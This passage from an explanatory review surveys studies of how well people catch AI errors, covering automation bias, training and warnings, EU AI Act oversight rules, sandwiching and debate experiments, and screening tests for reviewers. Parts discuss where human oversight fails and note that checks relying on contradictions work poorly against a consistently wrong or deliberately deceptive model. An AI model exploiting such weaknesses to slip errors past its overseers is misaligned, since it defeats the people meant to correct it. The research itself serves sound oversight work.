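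The experts revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a seeded error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

But leaving a rating unchanged was often the right response. Suppose an expert gave a video 4 for pacing, then saw that the AI had given it 1. If the expert disagreed and kept the 4, they had noticed the error and didn't need to do anything else. When experts did revise a rating after seeing a seeded error, only 17% of the revisions moved away from the correct score and towards the AI's wrong one.

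Whether such inaction is safe depends on whose answer stands by default. In this experiment the experts' own scores stood, so doing nothing kept the AI's error out. If a website published the AI's scores unless a reviewer changed them, a reviewer who disagreed with a score but left it alone could let the error through. Reviewers can also notice a problem but be unable to fix it, as happened with four of the bugs in the coding agent experiment. A catch rate based on what people notice will therefore sometimes overstate how many errors they stop.

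The study also shows how narrow expertise can be. The 12 experts had teaching experience, but they were not experts on everything the videos taught. In a video about meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, the narrator said that DNA copies itself during a stage called prophase I. It actually does so before the cell starts to divide. The AI noticed the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge.

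The 44% catch rate can't show whether expertise helped, because the study had no group without teaching experience. The standard for a correct score is also debatable, since the experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores, and a single researcher settled the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. As far as the researchers could test, the choice of reference scores had little effect on the catch rate. Their overall measure of how well experts separated good scores from bad stayed almost the same under five ways of setting the reference.

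### Experts doing their own work

Laboratory tasks may make experts look worse than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Those four had all tested experts on tasks that matched their work.

Among the studies that found automation bias, five had recruited online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk for tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two had tested experts on something outside their normal work, such as asking medical students to label articles by topic. Three had tested experts on realistic tasks, and these found much weaker evidence of the bias. (These groups add up to ten because the survey's lists of studies don't quite match.)

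Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the automation bias in earlier research came from participants who had no reason to review the AI's advice properly. Online workers often earn more by finishing quickly. If this explains the bias, the experts may have done better because they cared about the result, and a motivated novice might do nearly as well.

The comparison can't separate these possibilities, since the experts in realistic studies had more knowledge and more reason to use it. Many of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something they can see. The survey sorts a small number of studies by whether they found the bias, without estimating its overall size.

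The mammography experiment doesn't fit this view well. Its participants were radiologists, and reading mammograms is part of radiology, yet wrong advice had a very large effect on them. They knew that no patient was waiting for the answer, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. But a realistic task alone clearly doesn't remove the problem.

Expertise should help most when it gives people something of their own to compare with the AI's answer. Doctors had little of that in experiments led by Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, because their training couldn't help them predict how fictitious patients would respond to a treatment. An AI wrongly classified these patients as highly or only slightly sensitive to it. The doctors treated a series of the patients and saw who recovered, which was enough to learn, without any medical knowledge,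 that the two groups did not differ. According to DHInsights, a trade publication, the doctors still judged the treatment moderately effective for the low-sensitivity group, even in an experiment where it had no effect. They appeared no better at spotting the AI's errors than the lay people in an earlier study.

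## Does teaching people about AI help them catch its errors?

Employers can easily send reviewers on a course about AI, but it is hard to predict whether the course would help from studies that compare people who already know different amounts. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. Learning about AI may have made the second group more careful, but clinicians who read up on machine learning may also be more confident in their own judgement, which could explain the difference just as well. Likewise, training is only one of several possible reasons why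 the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often.

Experiments can solve this problem. If researchers randomly choose who gets a lesson, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so any later difference in how many errors they catch must come from the lesson or from chance.

### A few minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru ran an experiment like this with 36 Estonian students in their last year of secondary school. All read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. Nineteen, chosen at random, also read that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next piece of text. Their extra material explained its main limitations and how to use it wisely, and included screenshots of real mistakes. These 19 spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, compared with 0.9 minutes for the other 17.

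The students then tried eight maths puzzles from a competition for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a real answer from ChatGPT, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Students could use ChatGPT's answer or pick another from a list of four.

| | Read about how ChatGPT works and fails | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |
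| Right decisions to accept or reject | 57.2% | 62.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′), from the group averages | about 0.4 | about 0.7 |

Overall, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. Those who had read the longer text rejected slightly more wrong answers and many more right ones, so they seem to have become warier of ChatGPT without becoming better at judging it.

Only the change in how students treated right answers was statistically significant (p = .025). For wrong answers, the margin of error runs from about 27 points fewer acceptances to 13 points more. The text could therefore have given students useful help in rejecting wrong answers, and an experiment with 36 people would probably have missed it.

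Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put students off ChatGPT, because students would then have rejected more of its wrong answers too. But their figures don't rule this out. Suppose the longer text only made students more willing to reject answers, and didn't change their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (a d′ of 0.7). A group that rejected 36.8% of right answers would then have accepted about 35% of wrong ones, 21 points fewer than the group that read only the introduction. A drop of that size is within the margin of error.

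The students' bigger problem was that they found the puzzles hard. Of the 69 times they rejected a wrong answer, they then picked the right one only 22 times, or 32%. Guessing from the list of four would have given 25%. A lesson about language models couldn't have helped them much in solving the puzzles.

Students could have caught other errors just by reading carefully. In one puzzle, they had to find the heaviest of five objects. ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of −200 grams, but 19 of the 36 students still accepted its answer.

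Students who had read the longer text were more likely to say they now knew how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. An employer who judged the lesson by asking people what they had learned would have considered it a success. These students were not reliably more likely to say they knew ChatGPT's limitations, perhaps because they had already heard about them. They also took no longer to decide than the others.

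At least one short lesson has helped. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which people who read a five-minute text on AI accepted wrong advice less often and also rejected right advice less often. The evidence on general lessons is therefore mixed, and the Estonian experiment is too small to settle the question.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether teaching people about AI helps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically.

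Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions as well as the usual reference sources. Half the doctors had access to sound suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the patients. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

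Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each doctor was in, scored the doctors' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% for doctors given sound suggestions and 73.3% for those given the planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

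These averages cover all six patients, so they understate how much the wrong advice lowered scores. If both groups did equally well on the three patients with sound suggestions, the doctors shown planted errors scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

Automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, and the doctors who got wrong suggestions also went without correct ones. A doctor who spotted a planted error and then diagnosed the patient unaided could still score lower than a doctor who had read the right answer. But the gap is large enough that some doctors probably followed bad advice.

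The trial therefore suggests that automation bias can persist after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training reduced that bias, because every doctor had received it. The doctors lost 14 points on average across the six patients. If untrained doctors would have lost 28, the course halved the loss, but if they would also have lost 14, it made no difference. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign the training as well as the errors.

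### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

A warning is much easier to give than a course. Peters and Scharlau found that people accepted about as much advice when told to stay cautious as when they were not. Their results suggest that the instruction did slight harm. Compared with working alone, having the AI's advice raised participants' sensitivity (d′) by 0.85 in the cautioned group and 0.89 in the other group. The cautioned group improved less because it gained less from correct advice.

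(This wasn't a comparison between a warning and no warning. Both groups read that the AI was good at the task but might make some errors. The cautioned group also read that human intuition is a useful sign of an error, and that they should decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.)

Participants did notice when the AI got worse. TRR 318, the research programme in which Peters and Scharlau work, reports that participants' trust in the AI fell and never fully recovered, even after it improved. But they were no better at the task after the bad period than before it, with a d′ of about 2.0 both times.

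Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, had more success with warnings. Participants imagined they were clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue samples into diseased and healthy. The diagnosis depended only on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI's recommendation appeared above each of the first 60 samples. The AI was wrong about all ten samples with one particular mix of cells and right about the other 50.

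| What people read about the AI | Errors on the samples that the AI got wrong |
|---|---|
| First experiment: 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| First experiment: 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| First experiment: nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| Second experiment: AI can be biased and make mistakes | about 17% |
| Second experiment: no warning | about 30% |
| Third experiment: AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
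| Third experiment: no warning | 35% |
| Third experiment: same warning, but no AI to help | 4% |

In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than people who read nothing about its accuracy, but the difference was reliable only in the second half of the recommendations. Reading that 20% were wrong also seemed to work better than reading that 80% were correct, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

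The general warning in the second experiment also helped, and people who read it did about as well as the others on the samples that the AI got right. This is a better result than the Estonian one, where students rejected more right answers after the lesson.

The third experiment used the same warning and found almost no benefit while the AI was on. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because both have wide margins of error. A rough average of the two, weighted by their precision, is a reduction of about nine percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 16. That would be a worthwhile benefit from a two-sentence warning. But warned people with the AI's help still made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked without it.

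Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning stopped people from copying the AI's mistakes after the AI was switched off. In that part of the third experiment, the error rate was 15% for people who had the AI and read the warning, 24% for those who had the AI but no warning, and 6% for those who never had the AI. Only the unwarned group did reliably worse than the group that never had the AI. But to show that the warning worked, the warned group would have to do reliably better than the unwarned group, and it didn't.

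It is unclear how the warnings worked when they did. They can't have worked just by informing people that the AI made mistakes, because most people noticed that anyway. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about accuracy guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. Their guess was closer to the true figure of 17% than either of the other groups' guesses, yet they followed more wrong recommendations than either group did. They didn't use their rough knowledge of the AI's error rate when they saw a wrong recommendation.

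Task difficulty may explain why warnings helped in some of these experiments but not in Peters and Scharlau's. Anyone who looked carefully at the tissue samples could classify nearly all of them, so a warning only had to make people look. Peters and Scharlau's participants, working alone, had a d′ of about 0.95, which corresponds to being right about 68% of the time. Suspicion gave them a reason to look again, but a second look often wouldn't have shown them the right answer. The same applies to the Estonian students and their puzzles. This is a guess, since no experiment varied both task difficulty and the warning.

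### Knowing where the AI fails

None of these warnings told people which outputs to check. Suppose a coding agent writes 100 functions, ten of which are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 20 thoroughly. If they pick the 20 at random, they will find two errors on average. If a warning persuades them to work twice as long, they will find four. Now suppose that eight of the ten errors are in the 20 functions that handle refunds, and the reviewer learns that the agent often gets refunds wrong. They can check those 20 functions and find eight errors without doing any extra work.

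Some experimental evidence suggests that teaching people about AI helps them catch its errors. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment in which Chiang and Yin gave people a short text warning that the AI performed worse on data unlike its training data. People who read it relied significantly less on wrong advice. Leffrang and colleagues' result with programmers is also consistent with this, because knowing that the assistant couldn't see the data table gave people a reason to check the column names. But those researchers measured what programmers already knew and didn't teach them anything.

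Vicente and Matute's task would have been well suited to testing whether it helps to tell people where an AI fails, since the AI failed on only one mix of cells. They could have told one group which mix it was and compared that group with the people who read the general warning. Such specific information would help less with an AI whose errors are less predictable.

It also has risks. The reviewer who checks only the refund functions will miss the other two errors every time. The list of weaknesses can also go out of date when a new model arrives, as it did for the person who could recognise GPT-4o's writing but not o1-pro's.

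Practice at finding deliberately planted errors, with feedback on the ones they missed, might teach people about weaknesses that nobody has written down. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared this with ordinary training. The closest may be a course for second-year medical students described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026). It combined a lecture on what AI can and can't do with an exercise in which students used a chatbot while making a diagnosis.

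Indirect evidence suggests that feedback may help. In Jones and colleagues' study, participants gave in to an always-wrong assistant much less often if they learned the correct answers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. However, in *Knowing About Knowing*, a short tutorial with feedback on people's own reasoning mistakes made no reliable difference to how they used an AI's advice.

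These results don't establish that feedback would work with a good AI. People in Jones and colleagues' experiment only had to learn whether to trust an assistant that was always right or always wrong. An overseer has the harder task of learning which outputs to reject from an AI that is usually right. Ordinary feedback would show people few errors, and might even make them more complacent.

Seeded errors would provide more examples, but they could distort people's expectations. Someone who has practised on outputs that are wrong half the time may reject far too many outputs from an AI that is wrong one time in 20. A proper trial would therefore have to test people afterwards on new errors, at a realistic error rate.

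### What the EU AI Act assumes

The EU's AI Act relies on both general AI literacy and awareness of automation bias. In July 2026, the EU weakened the literacy requirement. Article 4 had required companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them to ensure that their staff were AI literate. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level (EUR-Lex).

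The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act, cites the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones, as a reason for weakening the duty, though it still describes developing AI literacy as crucial. Lawmakers did not base the change on evidence about whether literacy helps people catch errors.

The amendment did not change Article 14, on human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must provide a high-risk system in a way that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

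These oversight rules don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the high-risk rules the most consequential change in the amendment. Under *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to one group of high-risk systems, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by existing EU product laws.

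The trials most strongly support the requirement that overseers understand a system's limitations, if this means knowing where that particular system fails. They offer much less support for the idea that a general explanation of how AI works would serve the same purpose. A short course that leaves staff feeling better informed would probably count as a measure to support AI literacy under Article 4, but the Estonian students also felt better informed and made no better decisions.

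The evidence that making people aware of automation bias helps them catch errors is mixed and indirect. Vicente and Matute's warnings helped in two of three experiments, but they were about the AI's tendency to make mistakes, not people's tendency to go along with those mistakes, which is what Article 14 concerns. Someone can know that an AI makes mistakes and still believe they would notice them.

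People can't correct an AI's errors without the power to override it, but that power isn't enough. The Estonian students were free to reject every answer, and they still accepted half of the wrong ones.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 usually also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This could help even if neither person knows much about AI. If each person accepted half of the false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only a quarter of them. In practice both would accept more than that, because a face that closely resembles the suspect's is likely to fool them both.

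It will also be difficult to tell whether an organisation has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

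## Who should evaluate AI outputs when the AI may know more than the evaluator?

To measure how well someone catches an AI's errors, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong. This is hard when the AI knows more than the person checking it. "Sandwiching" experiments solve this problem by using an AI that knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts supervise the AI on questions they couldn't answer well alone, and the experts supply the right answers. The non-experts represent the position everyone would be in if AI overtook the experts too.

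Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022. People could talk to a language model while they answered exam questions on many subjects, or questions about long stories they didn't have time to read in full. They did better than both unaided people and the model alone. This was encouraging because it suggested that non-experts could correct a model that knew more than they did.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

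Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation. People may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. On those questions, they sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This pattern did not appear for the stories, where nobody could have known the answers beforehand. Harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations, so the transcripts don't prove the explanation.

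A judge who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can score well without evaluating any of the model's answers. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 two-choice questions right, and a judge knows the answers to 300. If the judge guessed the other 700, they would get about 650 right in total. If they defer to the model on those 700 instead, they will get about 825 right, which is also better than the model's score. But they will catch only 30% of the model's errors, assuming those errors are spread evenly across the questions.

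| | Model's errors | Errors on questions the judge knows | Share of errors caught | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors evenly spread | 250 | 75 | 30% | 82.5% |
| Errors mostly where the judge is ignorant | 250 | 25 | 10% | 77.5% |
| Better model, right about everything the judge knows | 100 | 0 | 0% | 90% |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first, since questions that are easy for people are often easy for models too. In the last row, the judge contributes nothing, and the score is the highest in the table.

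Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which this strategy would rarely work. They asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, which had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

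Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model. Afterwards they were right 69% of the time without the arguments and 73% with them. The model's original answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by copying them.

A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), has enough detail to estimate a catch rate. Participants ended up right on 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, and wrong on about 18% of those it had got right. This gives a d′ of about 0.6, so they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones only weakly. Even that overstates their ability to catch errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

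In 40 of the other cases, participants found contradictions in the model's replies, worked out the answer from several replies, or did both. Only one participant reported already knowing the answer. So people can sometimes evaluate an AI on a subject they don't know. Participants who had read arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, although this finding came from an exploratory analysis. Looking for contradictions would help much less with a model that was consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

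### Twenty minutes of research

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better sources. They paid 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants assigned a probability to each possible answer, read GPT-4's answer and revised their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and revised their probabilities a final time. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received questions to research that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

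GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants finished at 74% without the suggested research questions and 73% with them.

On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answers after doing their research. Many took a lack of contrary evidence as support. "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct," one wrote.

Becoming more confident in a wrong answer after researching it isn't always a mistake. Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes a third of an AI's wrong answers. If the AI is right 75% of the time, an answer that still seems right afterwards has about an 82% chance of being right. But people should lose nearly all confidence in the wrong answers they expose, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall. Participants' average rose instead. They may have overlooked or explained away evidence against the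 AI, which would be consistent with confirmation bias. There were also only 12 wrong answers, so some of the test questions may have been unusually misleading. The suggested research questions weren't much help, since experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Participants with experience of medicine, law or invented languages did not do detectably better. This is weak evidence against choosing specialists, because the analysis looked for the effect of each kind of experience across all 48 questions. For example, a nurse's knowledge might help a lot on questions about surgery but would not help on questions about Lojban, an invented language.

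### What should the evaluator see?

How an AI's work is presented to people can matter as much as how long they spend checking it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. The AI fact-checker they built judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time.

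The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of showing raters the AI's work on sentences like these. The best was to show its search results and quotations from websites, but not its reasoning or verdict.

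| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | reliably worse than with no help |

If each disagreement with the AI's verdict counts as a flag, showing raters only the evidence raised their sensitivity to AI errors (d′) from about 0.9 to 1.2. A relevant quotation can help a rater judge a sentence even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from that quotation. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict agreed with it more often, whether or not it was right. When Jain and colleagues combined the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from raters who had seen the evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

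In a later round, the evidence no longer helped raters from the same pool. They had more practice at fact-checking by then, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low. Practice therefore seems to have improved accuracy at least as much as the best form of AI help, although weaker raters may also have dropped out.

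*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks and found almost no benefit from combining people with AI. The questions covered topics including graduate-level science, long stories and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 49.9% for majority votes of lay people and 69.3% for the best combination of people and AI. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfectly choosing between their answers would have scored only about 78%. The model's confidence did little to identify those questions, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

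Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions where it was unsure. On 122 of these, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and only the larger gain was statistically significant. As in Shi and colleagues' experiments, the help mostly led people to agree with the model.

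In another method, the model split each question into smaller ones, and people answered those it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the stories but fell by 42 on the graduate-level science questions. It did not change on the deception tasks, because the model had split up the wrong problem. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, it could produce questions about gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People can't catch an error this way if the model's questions leave it out.

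Everyone in the study was a layperson, and Xu and colleagues say the results could be very different with experts. A chemist might catch errors in chemistry that a novice would miss however the evidence was presented.

### Judges who lack the debaters' information

In debate, a person judges between two opposing arguments. Several early experiments hid a text from the judges so that they would know less than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about stories they couldn't see, after listening to two human debaters who could. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used AI debaters and 30 human judges. The judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

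The researchers did not test human judges who could read the stories, but they expected such judges to score at least 89%. Debate may therefore have nearly made up for the missing text. But an "expert" in this experiment is anyone who has read the story. Debaters can tell a judge what happens in a story much more easily than they can teach the judge surgery, so the result is better evidence about judges who lack information than about judges who lack skill.

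The advantage of debate is less clear when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that, in this setting, the AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

Carro and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 507 people who weren't experts in the subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. In another group, where a single AI argued for one answer and was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3%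 to 48.8%.

The improvement in the judges' accuracy from 41% to 57.6% is smaller than it looks, because guessing after the debate would have raised it to 50%. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged, so the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points either way, which includes 50%. The other group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy.

None of these researchers had experts and non-experts judge the same debates. Judges' accuracy may also depend on what they pay attention to, as well as what they know. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Among those who explained their decisions, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. There were only four stories, though, so the physical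 evidence may have been a better guide to the right answer in some of them.

Researchers also often compare debate with an unrealistic alternative, a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always deferred to that adviser would be wrong half the time. A real AI might be right 95% of the time, and a judge who always accepted its answer would then be hard to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any method of scalable oversight had beaten judges who only heard a leading model argue for the answer it preferred. The methods may also work less well as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work on four oversight games in which the overseer won less often as the AI grew stronger.

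### Credentials, opinions or test results?

An employer choosing evaluators can look at their credentials, ask how well they understand AI, ask what they think of it, or test them.

Task expertise helped the programmers who fixed a coding agent's bugs, and credentials are some evidence of such expertise. But credentials can be misleading where people rarely learn whether they were right. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested 15 people with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests, in which a company shows users two versions of something and measures which does better. They predicted the results of 50 past tests correctly 48.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, and did no better when they were very confident. Their experience could easily have got them hired to make such predictions, though they weren't looking for an AI's errors and the task may be impossible for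 anyone.

Medical credentials did not guarantee success at finding errors in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of correct and flawed solutions to hard problems, with expert notes on the errors. A clinician who checked AI answers to medical questions correctly described the error in only 34% of the flawed ones, compared with 80% for the best AI model. This was only one person, and the researchers had selected the questions to be difficult. On surgery questions, a majority vote of three clinicians identified the errors in 85% of the flawed sentences, about as well as the best model.

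Self-rated AI knowledge is a worse guide than credentials because it has shown almost no connection with how well people handle an AI's advice. Attitude is more informative, but sceptics who miss fewer errors also wrongly flag more correct outputs. Both are measured by questionnaire, and employers could instead test directly how well people evaluate AI outputs.

Testing people directly has worked on a small scale. Russell and colleagues found most of their best human detectors of AI writing that way. But no published trial seems to have compared overseers chosen by a test with planted errors to overseers chosen by credentials.

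### A screening test

A test for people who will check an AI's work could go like this:

1. Collect outputs that the AI has produced on the actual job. Include errors that earlier reviewers missed and someone found later. Have at least two specialists agree on which outputs are correct.
2. Plant errors in some of the correct outputs. Use several kinds, from copying slips to mistaken assumptions, and record exactly what is wrong.
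3. Give candidates a mixture of right and wrong outputs, with the tools and time they would have at work. Don't tell them how many are wrong.
4. Ask for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 for each output, and a description of any fault they find.
5. Calculate each candidate's catch rate and false-alarm rate at several cut-off scores, counting a catch only if they described the real fault. Then compare the harm from missed errors with the cost of false alarms.
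6. Retest the best candidates on new outputs, because the top score in any group usually owes something to luck.

The descriptions in step 4 matter because people can reject an output for the wrong reason. In one part of *FindTheFlaws*, human experts were almost always right about whether a Python program was correct. But when they checked flawed arguments about such programs, their account of the flaw matched the reference answer only 60% of the time. When the argument reached the right conclusion by bad reasoning, the figure was 26%. (Some of those flaws may have been open to dispute, since the experts often disagreed with one another.)

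The test needs to be long to tell candidates apart. Suppose one candidate would catch 50% of errors in the long run and another 70%. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them, each would have to check about 90 wrong outputs. If 5% of the outputs were wrong, as they might be at work, each candidate would have to read 1,800 outputs. A test where 30% are wrong needs only 300, but candidates may become more suspicious than they would be on the job. The employer can correct for this later by planting a few errors in everyday work, as long as someone removes them before anyone uses the output.

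A more serious weakness is that seeded errors may not resemble real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits but only 31% of errors about what a company should count. Suppose an employer tests similar people using only slips, which are easy to plant, but four-fifths of the AI's real errors are about what to count. These people would catch about 82% of the errors in the test but only about 41% at work. The test could also rank candidates wrongly if careful readers are best at finding slips and accountants are best at finding the other errors.

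*FindTheFlaws* has the same limitation. Some of its errors are real mistakes by AI models, but people or models wrote others on purpose, and the researchers warn that a deceptive model might make different kinds of errors. An employer can check whether a test measures the right thing by recording errors that come to light months later and seeing whether the people who did best on the test let fewer of them through.

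Planting errors is especially useful when the AI knows more than any available expert, because someone who changes a step in a correct proof knows where that error is, even if they could never have found it themselves. But they can't be sure that the rest of the proof was right. Suppose 10 of every 100 supposedly correct outputs contain errors that nobody has noticed. An evaluator who catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs will flag about 16 of those 100, and all 16 will be counted as false alarms, although 7 are real errors. The better an evaluator is at finding errors the experts missed, the more of these mistaken false alarms they will have on their record, so a specialist should recheck any "false alarm" that comes with a clear explanation.

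### When a second reviewer helps

If one evaluator can't catch enough errors, an employer could use two and reject any output that either flags. Together they catch

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

where *c* is the first reviewer's catch rate and *r* is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches. Suppose each catches half of the errors when working alone. If their misses are unrelated, *r* is also a half, and together they catch 75%. If the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors and finds only a fifth of what the first missed, they catch 60%.

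A second reviewer also adds false alarms. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs, and the pair that catches 60% wrongly flags 15%. The pair's d′ is about 1.3, the same as for either person alone. Adding the second reviewer therefore has about the same effect as having one reviewer flag outputs more readily.

The best second reviewer is therefore someone who misses different errors, even if they don't catch more errors overall. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 errors in billing software. Sixty break the billing rules, and 40 are failures typical of coding agents, such as hiding an error message. A billing specialist catches 70% of the billing errors and 20% of the typical agent errors, while an engineer who knows coding agents well catches 30% and 80%. Each catches 50 errors.

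| Reviewers | Billing errors caught, out of 60 | Agent failures caught, out of 40 | Total caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two billing specialists | about 55 | about 14 | 69 |
| Two engineers | about 31 | about 38 | 69 |
| One of each | about 47 | about 34 | 81 |

This assumes that two people's misses are unrelated within each kind of error. People familiar with AI could be useful on such a panel even if they catch no more errors than anyone else, provided they catch different ones. Nobody seems to have tested this by building panels from people with different kinds of AI familiarity.

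Better evidence suggests that panels of similar judges add little. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of small AI models and found that the best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. The A/B testing specialists also had errors in common, and a majority vote of all 15 got 24 of the 50 predictions right. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied AI models from 58% to 64%, while panels of seven copies of one model went from 51% to 48%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

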